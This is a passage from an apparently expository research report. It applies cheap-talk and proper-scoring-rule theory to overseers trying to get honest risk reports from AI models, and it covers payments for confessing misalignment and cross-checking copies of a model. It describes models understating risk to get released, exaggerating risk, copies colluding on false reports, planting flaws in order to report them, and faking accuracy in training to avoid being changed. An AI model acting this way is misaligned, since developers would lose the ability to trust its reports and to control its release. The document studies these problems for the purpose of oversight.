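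Talk matters more when the bias is larger. Above b = 1/4, a single message reveals nothing, but Krishna and Morgan found a second kind of conversation that works up to b = 1/√8, or about 0.35. The adviser first says whether s is in a middle range or at one of the extremes. If it is at an extreme, a lottery decides whether the adviser may say which one. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) studies conversations in which at most one of the two possible messages in each round leads to further talk. It finds that for biases between 1/8 and 1/√8, every additional round improves the best result, no matter how many rounds there already are. Above 1/√8, conversations of this type reveal nothing, although a mediator can still help until b reaches 1/2.

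*Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) gives the most general result on long conversations. It characterizes the equilibrium payoffs of two-person games where one side is better informed and the parties can talk for as long as they like. In its analysis, a conversation alternates between messages that change the overseer's beliefs and lotteries that leave those beliefs unchanged but determine what happens next. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, so it doesn't strictly cover Crawford and Sobel's game. Chen and colleagues add that applying it there looks as hard as finding all the equilibria directly.

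Even unlimited talk cannot always replace a mediator. In *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*, Vida and Forges (2011) show that in finite games talk essentially can do so if each party first receives a private random signal from a common source and uses it to decide how to talk. Whoever supplies the signals never learns what the adviser knows, whereas an ordinary mediator learns all of it.

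### When the overseer acts between messages

So far we have assumed that the overseer makes one decision, at the end. Developers often make several decisions about the same model, such as how large a trial to run and then how widely to release it. *Dynamic Strategic Information Transmission* (Golosov, Skreta and colleagues, 2013) shows that when there are several decisions, a biased adviser can sometimes reveal the exact truth, which is impossible with a single message.

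Their simplest example has two decisions and an adviser that cares only about the first. In the first period, the adviser names a group of possible values of s that contains the true one. Some groups have four values, 1/8 − ε, 3/8 + ε, 4/8 + ε and 1 − ε, where ε is between 0 and 1/8. With ε = 0.05, for example, the group is 0.075, 0.425, 0.55 and 0.95. The remaining values form pairs equally far from 0.5, such as 0.2 and 0.8.

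Every group averages 0.5, so the overseer chooses 0.5 in the first period whatever the adviser says, and the adviser has no reason to name the wrong group. In the second period, the adviser says which member of the group is the true value. If s is 0.425 and b is 0.05, the adviser prefers a scale of 0.475. Telling the truth results in 0.425, which is closer to that than the 0.55 it would get by naming the next member up. In general, an adviser tells the truth at this stage if the members of its group are more than 2b apart. The closest members are 1/8 apart, so the method works whenever b is below 1/16.

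The overseer ends up knowing s exactly, but it has to make its first decision as if it knew nothing. In the example, it runs the trial at half scale even if the model has a 92.5% chance of causing a serious incident. The overseer must also be unable to work out s from the trial's results, so Golosov and colleagues assume it sees its payoffs only at the end.

The method fails if the adviser cares about the second decision at all. An adviser with s = 0.425 could name the group {0.025, 0.475, 0.6, 0.9} and later claim that s is 0.475. The first decision would still be 0.5, and the second would be exactly what the adviser wanted. Keeping the values within a group far apart prevents the adviser from lying about which of them is true, but not from naming a wrong group that contains a value close to the true one.

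To deter that lie, the early decisions have to differ between groups, so that an adviser who gains later by naming the wrong group loses as much at the start. But these early decisions are not the ones the overseer would choose for itself. The adviser therefore recommends them and threatens to babble for the rest of the game if the overseer does anything else. Golosov and colleagues prove that this can lead to full revelation when both parties care about all periods equally, but only under three conditions:

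- The bias must be at most 1/61.
- The overseer's prior must belong to a particular set.
- There must be enough periods.

The early decisions can be very bad for the overseer. In an example with four periods and b of about 1/61, the first recommendations are all around 0.8 or higher, even when s is close to zero. The overseer would have to begin by releasing a dangerous model nearly fully to learn that it is dangerous. In a longer relationship the adviser has more to gain from lying, so the early decisions must be correspondingly worse to deter lying, and the loss is not spread over more good decisions.

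An overseer that is far more patient than the adviser can do much better, with an average loss that approaches zero for nearly all priors and any b below 1/16. Golosov and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason to hire consultants instead of permanent advisers. If the overseer cares only about the final decision, the method works for b below 1/16 with any prior.

They also give an example with b = 0.256, where a single message would reveal nothing. A piano teacher tells parents that their child is either "interesting" or average. "Interesting" covers the least talented 6% and the most talented 2%, and the teacher tells the parents which group their child is in only at the next meeting. Over two equally important decisions, the parents' expected loss falls from 0.167 to 0.144. With the same approach to releases, a heavily biased model could warn of the very worst cases, but only by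 first grouping them with the very best.

### Controlling what the adviser learns

An overseer can sometimes control how much the adviser learns, and when. In *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk* (Ivanov, 2015), the overseer sets a series of tests whose results only the adviser sees. The first test might show whether s is above 0.95, the next whether it is above 0.90, and so on in steps of 0.05. After each test, the adviser reports the result. Once the adviser reports "above", the overseer chooses the middle of the latest step, and the tests end.

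Suppose the adviser has just learned that s is between 0.80 and 0.85. With b = 0.1, it wants a scale of about 0.925, but it has already reported that s is below 0.85. The highest scale it can still get is 0.825, which it gets by telling the truth. If it has instead learned only that s is below 0.80, then s is 0.40 on average and it wants a scale of about 0.50. Falsely reporting that s is above 0.80 would get it 0.825, which is much too high, so it tells the truth and waits for the next test.

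The adviser's incentive to claim "above" grows as the remaining range shrinks. With very small steps, the adviser reports truthfully until the cut-off reaches 4b, which is 0.4 here. If the tests stop there, the overseer's expected squared error is about 6.5/1200, compared with 36/1200 for the best conversation with an adviser that knew s from the start.

The remaining uncertainty is all about high-risk models. A model with a 61% risk and one with a 99% risk would both get the answer "below" on every test, and the overseer would choose a scale of 0.2 for both. With a single message, by contrast, the shortest intervals cover the least safe models. An overseer worried mainly about the worst cases might therefore prefer the single message, despite its larger average error.

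The method also requires that the adviser not know s at the start. An adviser that already knew s to be 0.70 would want 0.80, and would falsely report "above" at the test for 0.80. Ivanov shows that some prior knowledge is harmless, such as knowing whether s is above or below some level. Ignorance of s may be easier to ensure with models than with human experts, since Blandfort and Pawar's models predicted their own behaviour poorly. The method is useful only where the adviser has to carry out or interpret the tests, because an overseer that can read the results itself doesn't need the adviser's report. Ivanov's example is the US military, which tests its own weapons and reports to Congress. He suggests testing a weapon at successively lower temperatures to find the highest at which it works.

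In an earlier paper (2013), Ivanov showed that the overseer can learn the state perfectly if each new test depends on the adviser's previous reports. The 2015 method instead fixes the series of tests in advance. The 2013 method is more fragile, because it can fail if the adviser has a little private knowledge.

### Credibility built and spent

An adviser who answers a series of different questions can build a track record if the overseer later learns the truth. In a 1985 model by Joel Sobel, which Valsecchi summarizes, the overseer doesn't know whether the adviser is a "friend", who shares the overseer's aims, or an "enemy", who opposes them. Because the overseer checks each answer afterwards, an enemy also has reason to tell the truth for a while. It builds credibility by answering honestly when it would gain little from lying, then lies when a lie is worth more to it than its reputation.

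A record on minor questions is therefore weak evidence about a major one. If friends and enemies both answer the minor questions truthfully, the overseer is as unsure which kind of adviser it has after a hundred correct answers as it was before. Suppose the next question is the release case, with the risk p equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A friend says "low" only when p is at most 10%, while the enemy wants release whatever the risk and always says "low". The enemy therefore says "low" ten times as often as a friend does, and the average risk when it does so is 50%. The overseer must already be almost 99% sure that the adviser is a friend for the average risk after "low" to be within the 10% limit.

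Stephen Morris showed in 2001 that concern for reputation can also lead an adviser to misreport even when it shares the overseer's aims. Suppose half of all models are biased towards release and always report "low", while the rest report truthfully. On a minor question, "low" is the true answer half the time, and nobody checks afterwards. If a model reports "high", the overseer can conclude that it is unbiased. If it reports "low", the overseer lowers the probability that it is unbiased from 1/2 to 1/3. When a more important question will follow, an unbiased model therefore has a reason to report "high" even when the truth is "low", so that the overseer will believe its later report.

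A model that exaggerates a risk with good motives is still giving a false report. Once overseers expect exaggeration, a "high" estimate is less informative, and when the later question is important enough, the first answer carries no information. Overseers therefore cannot assume that exaggeration is safe, because the model's warnings may not distinguish dangerous cases from harmless ones. Chung and Harbaugh (2017), in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, tested a simplified game of this kind with people. When decision makers were unsure whether an expert was biased, biased experts lied more, and unbiased experts also gave slanted recommendations.

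### Threats that both sides would rather drop

If the overseer and the adviser expect to deal with each other indefinitely, and the truth about each question becomes known, the overseer could threaten never to listen again after a lie. A patient adviser would lose more from being ignored than it could gain from any single lie, so it would report truthfully every time, and the overseer would get the best possible outcome.

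Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, object that the overseer wouldn't want to carry out the threat to ignore the adviser forever after a lie. Doing so hurts both of them, so both would gain by agreeing to start again. An adviser that foresees this has little reason to fear the threat. Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore require an equilibrium to be *renegotiation-proof*, meaning that the parties never reach a point where both would be better off switching to another part of the same plan.

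Under this requirement, the overseer can't get its best outcome or come close to it. If the overseer always received the truth and used that information entirely for its own purposes, punishing the adviser would mean making different decisions, which would be worse for the overseer too. Both would then want to cancel the punishment. For the punishment to be credible, the normal arrangement must leave room for the overseer to do better while the adviser is being punished.

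The result is a compromise. The adviser might report s truthfully while the overseer chooses s + 0.04, between the s it wants and the s + 0.1 the adviser wants. Or the adviser might inflate its reports by 0.04 while the overseer knowingly acts as if it believed them. In this example the overseer's loss is 0.0016, far below the 0.03 it can achieve by talking about one decision. If the adviser breaks the agreement, the overseer punishes it by choosing exactly s when s is low and a scale well below what the adviser wants when s is high. The adviser still tells the truth during this punishment. If the overseer breaks the agreement, the adviser becomes vague about low values, and the overseer has to choose what suits the adviser.

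A developer that wants honest reports from the same biased model over many decisions may therefore have to accept somewhat more risk on each decision than it would like. If it refuses, it should not expect the reports to stay honest.

The theory also assumes that lies are discovered. In the main version, each party observes the other's whole strategy after every round. Kivinen and Kuzmics argue that seeing the actual state, message and decision would essentially be enough, but a developer sees less than that. It sees only whether a release led to an incident, and it learns nothing when it blocks a release.

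Suppose a model reports an 8% risk of a serious incident before each of 100 comparable releases, and the developer punishes it if there are 12 or more incidents. If the true risk is 8%, the developer will punish an honest model about 10% of the time. If the true risk is 15%, the developer will fail to punish the lie about 16% of the time. Few developers will make 100 comparable releases, and none would want the roughly 15 serious incidents expected at the higher risk.

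### What the parties have to be able to do

In Krishna and Morgan's conversation, the overseer has to stop listening in 4/9 of the cases where the adviser says "high", although it would always gain by hearing more. The overseer can't easily promise to stop when the adviser is a model, because it can open a new session and ask again. A model that expects this no longer faces a gamble, and the conversation loses its advantage over a single message. A mediator has the same weakness, since an overseer that reads the mediator's logs can undo the noise the mediator adds.

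The adviser may also have to be willing to go silent. Golosov and colleagues rely on the threat of babbling to make the overseer follow the adviser's early recommendations, and Ivanov relies on it to stop the overseer from changing the tests. Training a model always to share what it knows weakens this threat. This matters less for Ivanov's method, because the developer could publicly commit to a fixed series of tests. The problem is more serious for Golosov and colleagues' method, because the overseer must be willing to make decisions it knows to be bad.

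The results also rely on opposite assumptions about how much the adviser cares about the future. Getting the truth over two periods is easy if the adviser ignores later decisions, while reputation and punishment work only if it cares about them a great deal. Nobody knows which assumption fits a given model better, and a model that its developer will soon retrain or replace may have few later decisions to care about.

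Finally, both parties have to know the bias and follow the same plan, which in these equilibria can mean agreeing on exact cut-offs, odds and punishments. Golosov and colleagues call their equilibria "admittedly complex" and do not claim that anyone communicates this way. They wanted to find out whether a biased adviser could be brought to reveal everything. An overseer and a new model that have never agreed on such a plan could exchange many messages and still learn no more than they would from one.

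## Theory: scoring and paying for a reported probability

An overseer that will later see the outcome can promise the adviser a reward that depends on both the forecast and the outcome. A *proper scoring rule* is a reward whose expected value is highest when the adviser states its true belief. Such a rule is enough to get an honest forecast from an adviser that cares only about its score, but not from one that also cares about the decision based on the forecast.

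### The Brier reward and the logarithmic score

Suppose the adviser believes that the risk is p and reports r. It loses S times the Brier score, where the weight S sets how much is at stake. Its expected loss is

$$S\left[p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2\right]=S\left[(r-p)^2+p(1-p)\right]$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the one before it is zero only when r = p. The adviser therefore does best by reporting p, and any other report costs the adviser S(r − p)² on average.

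This rule barely penalizes small lies. An adviser that reports 0 when the true probability is 0.1% expects to lose 0.001² × S, or one millionth of the stake, so almost any incentive to report 0 would outweigh the penalty.

The logarithmic score is also proper, and it is stricter here. It gives the adviser S ln r if there is an incident and S ln(1 − r) if there is none. An adviser that reports 0 loses an infinite amount if an incident follows, so no adviser that believes the risk is 0.1% would report 0. The logarithmic score also penalizes less extreme lies relatively more than the Brier score does. Under the Brier score, the loss from reporting 0.01% when the true risk is 0.1% is about five millionths of the loss from reporting 50% when the true risk is 10%. Under the logarithmic score, it is about 0.4%.

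But nobody can pay an infinite penalty, so a real scheme needs a lowest permitted report, such as one in 10,000, and can't distinguish risks below it. The penalty also falls almost entirely on the rare cases with an incident. An adviser that reports 0.01% instead of an honest 0.1% scores slightly better in 999 cases out of 1,000 and much worse in the other one, so if it forecasts only a single release, it will probably gain by lying.

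There are many other proper rules, roughly one for every strictly convex function, according to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). *Proper Calibeating* (2026) shows that every proper rule is equivalent to the payoff from some decision problem for someone acting on the forecast, which helps in choosing among the rules. In the release case, with its 10% limit, the overseer could give the adviser 0.1 after a safe release, take 0.9 after an incident, and pay nothing if it blocks the release. The adviser's expected gain from a release is then 10% − p, the same as the overseer's. This rule is proper, but it gives the adviser no reason to distinguish 11% from 90%, because both lead to a block. The Brier score corresponds to an overseer whose limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The logarithmic score puts far more weight on limits near 0 or 100%, which is why it is better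 at small probabilities.

Proper rules also differ in how strongly they reward gathering information. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, an expert can pay to flip a coin before forecasting. The expert reports honestly under every proper rule but flips the coin more often under some rules than others. An overseer that wants a model to run extra tests on itself before answering therefore has to choose a rule that makes the effort worthwhile.

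All of this assumes that the adviser maximizes its average reward. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) considers advisers that dislike variation in their reward, which can make an otherwise proper rule improper. Suppose the payment is 1 minus the Brier score and the adviser's utility is the square root of the payment. If it believes the risk is 10%, its best report is about 17%, which slightly lowers its average payment but raises its payment if an incident happens. The overseer can correct this by paying the square of the original amount, which cancels the square root, but it has to know how the adviser values money.

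### A stake in the decision

A model may also gain or lose from what the overseer does with its report. Suppose it loses k for each unit of reported risk, perhaps because the developer narrows the release in proportion. It then minimizes S(r − p)² + kr, and its best report is

$$r=p-\frac{k}{2S}$$

With k = 1 and S = 10, every report is five percentage points too low, and an overseer that knows k and S can add the five points back. This doesn't work for risks below 5%, because a model can't report a negative risk and so reports 0 for all of them. The logarithmic score avoids this problem. With the same k and S, a model with a 1% risk reports about 0.9%, and the overseer can still recover the 1%.

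A limit does more damage than a proportional stake. Let release be worth V to the model, and let the developer release whenever the report is at most 10%. A model whose true risk is above 10% can report 10% at an expected cost of S(p − 0.1)², and it will do so whenever this is less than V. It therefore understates any risk up to

$$0.1+\sqrt{V/S}$$

With V = 1 and S = 10, this is about 42%. Models with risks below 10% report them truthfully, and all those with risks between 10% and 42% report 10%. No correction can recover the individual risks from these identical reports. To limit the overshoot to five percentage points, the developer needs S = 400, which makes the penalty for the worst possible forecast 400 times the value of release to the model.

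Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, show that the developer can still make the right decisions by moving the limit to the point where a model with a true risk of exactly 10% would lose as much in expected score by reporting the limit as it would gain from release. With S = 400, that limit is 5%. Models with true risks between 5% and 10% then report 5%, and the developer releases them. Models with risks above 10% would lose more than V by reporting 5%, so they report their true risk and the developer blocks them.

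| Weight S, with V = 1 | Highest risk released if the limit stays at 10% | Limit that restores the right decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 42% | none |
| 100 | 20% | 0% |
| 400 | 15% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 9% |

With S = 10, a model with a 10% risk loses only 0.1 in expected score by reporting 0, a tenth of what release is worth, so no limit on the reported risk keeps the riskier models out. Lovén and Tarkoma propose reducing the expected gain from reporting 0 by approving at random. If the developer releases one in ten of the models that report 0, reporting 0 is worthwhile only for models with risks up to 10%. The developer can then sort the models correctly, but blocks nine out of ten of the good ones. Under the logarithmic score, a suitable limit always exists because the expected penalty for reporting 0 is infinite. With S = 10, that limit is about 1.7%.

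With S = 400, the developer could replace the sudden cut-off with a chance of release that falls steadily from 100% at a report of 5% to zero at 7.5%, and the decisions would be the same. A gentler slope would lead to some wrong decisions.

Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, as long as a suitable limit exists, even the best approval rule always gives some models a reason to misreport. This is harmless if the developer uses the number only to decide on release, but it is a problem if an insurer also uses it to set a premium, because the insurer would treat a reported 5% as the true risk, which could be anything up to 10%.

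The moved limit doesn't depend on how common each level of risk is, which removes one of the hardest requirements of the cheap-talk models. But it depends on V/S, and nobody has measured V for a real model. If the developer sets the limit at 5% believing V is 1 when it is really 4, every model with a risk of up to 15% will pass. Checking reports against outcomes is slow, because the number of outcomes needed to detect an understatement grows with the inverse square of its size.

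### Cancelling the stake

The alternative is to remove the model's reason to lie. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in a park or, if rain is likely, in a banquet hall. The weather forecaster may be related to the hall's owner and so gain if the ceremony is held there. If the mayor knows what the forecaster gains from each choice, she can set the payments so that payment and private gain together form a proper score. In the release case, the developer would charge the model V whenever it released the model, and honest reporting would then be the model's best strategy even if S were small.

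If the developer knows V only roughly, some of the stake remains. Boutilier bounds how much the expert will misreport and how much the decision-maker will lose as a result. If the estimate of V is off by at most 0.1, for example, S = 40 is enough to limit the overshoot to five points, instead of the 400 needed before. Boutilier also finds that the penalty needs to be steep only near the decision boundary, so the developer can concentrate it on reports around 10%.

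Lovén and Tarkoma object that a model with no money of its own can't pay such a charge if earlier training has already fixed its rewards. They also show that, where a suitable limit exists, the charge makes the reported probability honest but doesn't improve decisions.

### Outcomes that only one choice reveals

So far the adviser's forecast has been scored whatever the overseer decided. The mayor can do this because she sees whether it rains wherever she holds the ceremony. A developer sees an outcome only if it releases the model, and if it applies the Brier penalty only then, it penalizes models for being released. With S = 400, a model that honestly reports a 5% risk faces an expected penalty 19 times what release is worth to it, so it would exaggerate its risk in order to be blocked. Arghal and colleagues identify a similar motive in an agent that cares about its reputation and expects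 to fail, since it can protect its record by getting the user to reject it.

Othman and Sandholm pointed out the general problem in 2010. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates it with a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever is more likely to make a profit. Earlier forecasters have put the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. The company pays the expert for improving on the previous forecast for the investment it chooses. If the expert reports honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because it did not change the wind forecast. If the expert reports 1/3 for solar but claims that wind is certain to fail, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9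 for correcting the solar forecast.

To remove this incentive, the company must give every option some chance of being chosen, however bad the forecast. It can then increase the score when it picks an unlikely option, so that the expert's average score doesn't depend on the decision. For a developer, this would mean occasionally releasing a model with a reported risk of 60%. If it did so one time in 100, it would have to multiply the score by 100 in those cases, so a weight of 400 would become 40,000. Chen and colleagues prove that no rule can reward honesty about every option without this kind of randomness.

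The overseer can avoid the randomness by asking for less than the full set of probabilities. Chen and colleagues show that an overseer that maximizes its expected gain can always reward an expert for recommending the best option. The payment of 0.1 or −0.9 described above is a reward of this kind for a decision about a release. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that the overseer can also get an honest probability for the option it chooses, but not for the ones it rejects.

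For example, the developer could release the model only if the model reports a risk r below 10%, and pay it nothing if the release is blocked. After a release, the developer would pay the model 100 × (0.01 − r²) if there was no incident and charge it 100 × (0.1 − r)(1.9 − r) if there was. If the risk is 2%, the model's expected payment is 0.64 if it reports 2% and 0.60 if it reports 0. If the risk is above 10%, any report that leads to release gives the model an expected loss. But when a release is blocked, the developer doesn't learn how far above 10% the risk is.

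This payment works only if the model has no other interest in being released. The payment and the charge both approach zero as the reported risk nears 10%, so a model that values release could report just under 10%, whatever its risk, and lose almost nothing. To prevent this, the developer would again have to know V and charge for it.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A warning that leads to a repair changes the risk it describes. Suppose a repair would reduce a model's risk from 30% to 2%, and the developer makes it only if the model reports a risk above 10%. If the model reports 30%, the risk falls to 2%. If it reports 2%, the developer makes no repair and the risk stays at 30%. No report can match the risk that results from it. Under the Brier score, the model does best by reporting barely more than 10%, the closest it can get to 2% while still triggering the repair. It would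 report the same number if the unrepaired risk were 90%, so the developer wouldn't learn how urgent the repair was.

In other cases, more than one forecast could prove accurate. If a forecaster reports a 30% chance that a bank will fail, depositors might stay calm and the chance would remain 30%. If it reports 99%, they might withdraw their money and the bank would almost certainly fail. Both forecasts would be accurate, but the expected Brier penalty is 0.21 for the first and about 0.01 for the second. A forecaster that cares only about its score would report 99% and start the bank run, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict.

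Oesterheld and colleagues showed in 2023 that strictly proper rules do not in general reward forecasts that come true once people react to them. For events with two outcomes, they found rules that bring the best report as close as desired to such a forecast, provided the forecast has only a limited effect on the outcome. They proved that no such rules exist for three or more outcomes. The repair example violates the limited-effect condition, because a tiny change in the report changes the risk by 28 points.

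Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed in 2017 that the overseer should sometimes hide the forecast from everyone, and score it only in those cases. The adviser has nothing to gain by influencing people, because nobody reads the forecasts that count towards its score. It therefore forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which is what the developer wants to know in the repair example. However, the developer would have to release some models without reading the adviser's warnings about them, and the method works only if the adviser doesn't care about the forecasts that people do read.

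In 2024, Hudson proposed scoring two forecasters against each other, so that one gains exactly what the other loses. Neither can then gain by steering the overseer towards a predictable option, because its rival would forecast that option just as well. The method requires that the two have the same information and don't cooperate, but two copies of a model might cooperate.

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

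Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster that knows nothing about the events can pass a calibration test in the long run, whatever happens, if it can choose its forecasts partly at random. This is a drawback for an overseer who would rather test a long record of forecasts for calibration than score each one.

The forecaster only needs to keep count of its own past errors. Suppose it forecasts in steps of 10%, from 0% to 100%. The 0% level can't have been too high and the 100% level can't have been too low, so unless some level has been exactly right, there must be two neighbouring levels where the lower one has been too low and the upper one too high. For example, incidents might have followed 14% of its "10%" forecasts and 17% of its "20%" forecasts. The forecaster then picks one of these two levels at random. If an incident follows, the record gets worse if it picked 10% and better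 if it picked 20%. If no incident follows, the reverse happens. With suitable odds of picking each level, these effects roughly cancel on average, and over a long series every level ends up close to calibrated.

Such forecasts can be as uninformative as Flat's constant 20% was, so the overseer should also look at resolution, which the Brier score includes.

A heavy penalty for miscalibration doesn't make a biased adviser fully honest either. Guo and Shmaya (2021) studied a forecaster that wants to influence a customer and is penalized for miscalibrated forecasts. When the penalty is high, the forecaster can do as well as if it had committed to a disclosure rule in advance. In the release case, that rule gets every risk from 0 to 20% approved. Saying "10%" for all of them is perfectly calibrated, but the developer gains nothing. When the penalty is low, the forecaster uses more distinct forecasts,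 and the customer responds less to them.

### Paying an AI system to reveal a risk

Some researchers propose paying AI systems directly, including for revealing that they are *misaligned* (pursuing goals their developers didn't intend). Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests giving each running copy of a model a wage in money or computing power, to spend as it likes, subject to some vetting. A model that rebelled and failed would lose its wage. A model that revealed its misalignment could receive a larger sum, and the developer could then study that model instead of running many copies of it.

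The price depends mostly on the model's attitude to risk. Suppose it thinks that it has a 50% chance of taking over the world, and a 51% chance of being paid if it cooperates. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, the developer would have to offer it nearly everything. Forethought therefore proposes training models to be risk-averse, with a utility function such as u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is wealth in dollars. For such a model, the price of cooperation x satisfies

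$$0.51\left(1-e^{-0.01x}\right)=0.50$$

which gives about $394, or a wage of about 10 cents a day. A model with 10,000 times less aversion to risk would need $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day. Forethought argues that this could still be economical for a very capable model. The figures illustrate the logic and say nothing about the preferences of existing models, and nobody knows whether developers could train this kind of risk aversion reliably. A model that had it would also distort its forecasts under an ordinary scoring rule, unless the overseer adjusted the payments.

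The promise has to be credible. If the model put the chance of payment at 49% instead of 51%, no sum would be enough, while at 90% the required payment would fall to about $81. Forethought argues that models will find small promises easier to believe, because they cost the developer little to keep and the developer can build a long record of keeping them.

Models have good reasons to doubt such promises. Researchers regularly lie to them in tests, developers control much of what they see, anyone can claim to speak for the developer, and no law prohibits defrauding an AI. Lukas Finnveden has proposed that companies publish an honesty policy stating when they intend to tell their models the truth. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* sets out what such a policy might contain, although it is presented as a rough research note.

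The company would reserve a pair of markers for statements that it promises are true. Only designated administrators could use the markers, and filters would remove them from everyone else's messages. A compliance officer would review every use and publish a quarterly report. The draft allows false statements between the markers only in the text used for initial training and in attack tests on models that have learned not to trust the markers. The company would also keep the weights of its deployed models so that it could compensate the models later.

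The policy conflicts with some safety research. A researcher may want to offer a model a fake deal to see whether it confesses, but every fake deal makes real ones harder to believe. The draft would allow such tests on models that know the policy, since they can see that the markers are missing. It would prohibit false offers of cooperation to models that researchers have made unaware of the policy, again with an exception for some attack tests. A model might still suspect that the policy itself is part of a test.

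Promising payment for confessions can produce false ones even when the model fully believes the promise. Suppose 5% of models are misaligned and all of them confess in return for payment. If one in ten of the others also confesses to get the payment, only about a third of the confessions are true. Payments for warnings have the same problem. A payment of V to a model that reports a high risk exactly makes up for the lost release, but a larger payment makes safe models exaggerate their risk. With S = 40, overpaying by 0.1 is enough to make models with risks between 5% and 10% report a risk above the limit.

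The developer could pay only for a confession it can verify, such as one that reveals a hidden flaw it can reproduce. This rule excludes a model that can only say it would behave badly in some future situation. The developer could also dock the wage of a model that makes a false confession. If its checks miss one false confession in ten and the reward is $100, a model that maximizes its average income will avoid false confessions only if it would lose more than about $11 when caught. Paying for confirmed faults also creates a problem when the model writes the code it inspects, because it could plant faults to report.

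### Why training is different from payment

A payment gives the adviser a reason to tell the truth but doesn't change its preferences. A reward in training changes the adviser itself, by adjusting the model's weights so that outputs like the ones that scored well become more likely. This can happen whether or not the model wants a reward or knows that there is one. Training also involves no promise, so it doesn't matter whether the model would believe one.

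The formulas for a stake in the decision also apply when training rewards a model both for accuracy and for getting approval. Such training favours understated risks, even in a model that had no interest in approval at the start. In this case V comes from the reward the developer set, perhaps unintentionally, and the developer can reduce it by rewarding approval less or accuracy more. Lovén and Tarkoma recommend this for high-stakes uses. However, changing the reward doesn't necessarily remove a preference for release that the model has already acquired.

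Rewarding confessions in training is riskier than paying for them. If the developer can't tell true confessions from false ones, rewarding them trains the model to confess more often, whether or not the confessions are true. Rewarding accurate forecasts is safer, but the developer can do it only on questions with known answers. Peer prediction, which pays several advisers according to how their reports relate to one another, is meant to work without known answers. Experiments with models trained on scoring rules can test whether accurate forecasting carries over to new questions. They can't easily rule out that a model forecasts accurately in training only to avoid being changed, which is the incentive that AISI describes. Such a model could still report 8% when it believed that the risk of its own release was 15%.

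## Theory: several advisers, or several copies of one model

An overseer that can't check a report against the outcome may still be able to check it against a second report. How much this helps depends on the two advisers' goals, whether one sees the other's report before answering, and whether they make the same mistakes.

### Two advisers who speak in turn

In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan studied two advisers who both know the truth and speak one after the other. If both are biased in the same direction, the overseer does no better than by asking only the less biased one. Suppose each wants a release 0.1 wider than the overseer does. If the first overstates the model's safety by 0.1, the second has no reason to object, because it also wants the wider release.

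If the advisers are biased in opposite directions, consulting both helps. In the game from the earlier sections, s is the probability that a release causes no serious incident, and the overseer wants the scale of the release to equal s. Suppose one adviser wants s + 0.1 and the other wants s − 0.1. The overseer chooses 0.9 if both say s is above 0.8, 0.1 if both say it is below 0.2, and 0.5 otherwise. At s = 0.8, the cautious adviser wants 0.7, which is halfway between 0.5 and 0.9, so it agrees to 0.9 only when s is above 0.8. For the same reason, the other adviser agrees to 0.1 only when s is below 0.2. The overseer's expected squared error is 0.019, compared with 0.031 for the best single message from either adviser alone. Krishna and Morgan also showed that the overseer may learn s exactly if the first adviser can reply to the second.

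Opposed advisers are less useful in the release case. Suppose one model favours release at any risk up to 30%, and another only up to 5%. Between those limits, the first always favours release and the second always favours blocking. If the first model had an answer that secured a release at 6% despite the second's opposition, it would give the same answer at 29%. The overseer therefore can't distinguish between risks in this range, and since they average 17.5%, it blocks every model in it. It releases only models with risks below 5%, as it would if it asked only the cautious model.

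### Advisers who can't hear each other

Two advisers with the same bias become much more useful if they report privately and at the same time. In the game with a scale, the overseer can believe whichever report describes the model as less safe. Overstating s then changes nothing, because the other report is lower. Understating s leads to a narrower release, which the adviser doesn't want. Each adviser therefore does best by telling the truth, as long as it expects the other to do so.

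The same approach works in the release case, but only weakly. Suppose two models both favour release up to a risk of 30%, and the overseer releases only if both report a risk of at most 10%. If the true risk is 20% and one model reports that, the other gains nothing by reporting 8%. But it loses nothing either, and if both report 8%, the overseer releases, which both favour. A penalty for contradictory reports would deter a model from lying alone, but it wouldn't stop both from giving the same false report.

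In *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021) also let the advisers choose what to find out. If two advisers run the same test and see the same result but their reports contradict each other, one of them lied. The overseer doesn't know which, so it needs a response that hurts a liar whatever the true result was. Atakan and colleagues prove that such a response exists if the advisers have identical preferences and run the test they would have chosen if they could commit to reporting its result. In the release case with a 30% limit, that test shows only whether the risk is at most 20%. Two models could therefore get the benefit of commitment without being able to commit, and the overseer would gain nothing, though other equilibria can be better for it.

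Cross-checking is harder when honest advisers can disagree. If two advisers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they contradict each other in 32% of cases, so an overseer that punished every contradiction would often punish honest advisers. According to Atakan and colleagues, Ambrus and Lu showed in 2014 that advisers who see the truth imperfectly can still reveal almost all of it if the range of possible states is large enough.

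Battaglini showed in 2002 that two advisers can reveal everything about a decision with several dimensions if their biases point in different directions. Suppose a developer has to set the strength of a model's cyber and biological safeguards. One adviser wants weaker cyber safeguards than the developer does but agrees about the biological ones, and the other wants weaker biological safeguards but agrees about cyber. The developer asks the first adviser only about biological safeguards and the second only about cyber. Two copies of an adviser that wants both safeguards weaker by the same amount would be honest only about the difference between them, so the developer still wouldn't know how strong the safeguards should be overall. The developer also has to know the advisers' biases, and Ambrus and Takahashi showed in 2008 that the result can fail when the possible states are bounded, as probabilities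 are.

### Debate

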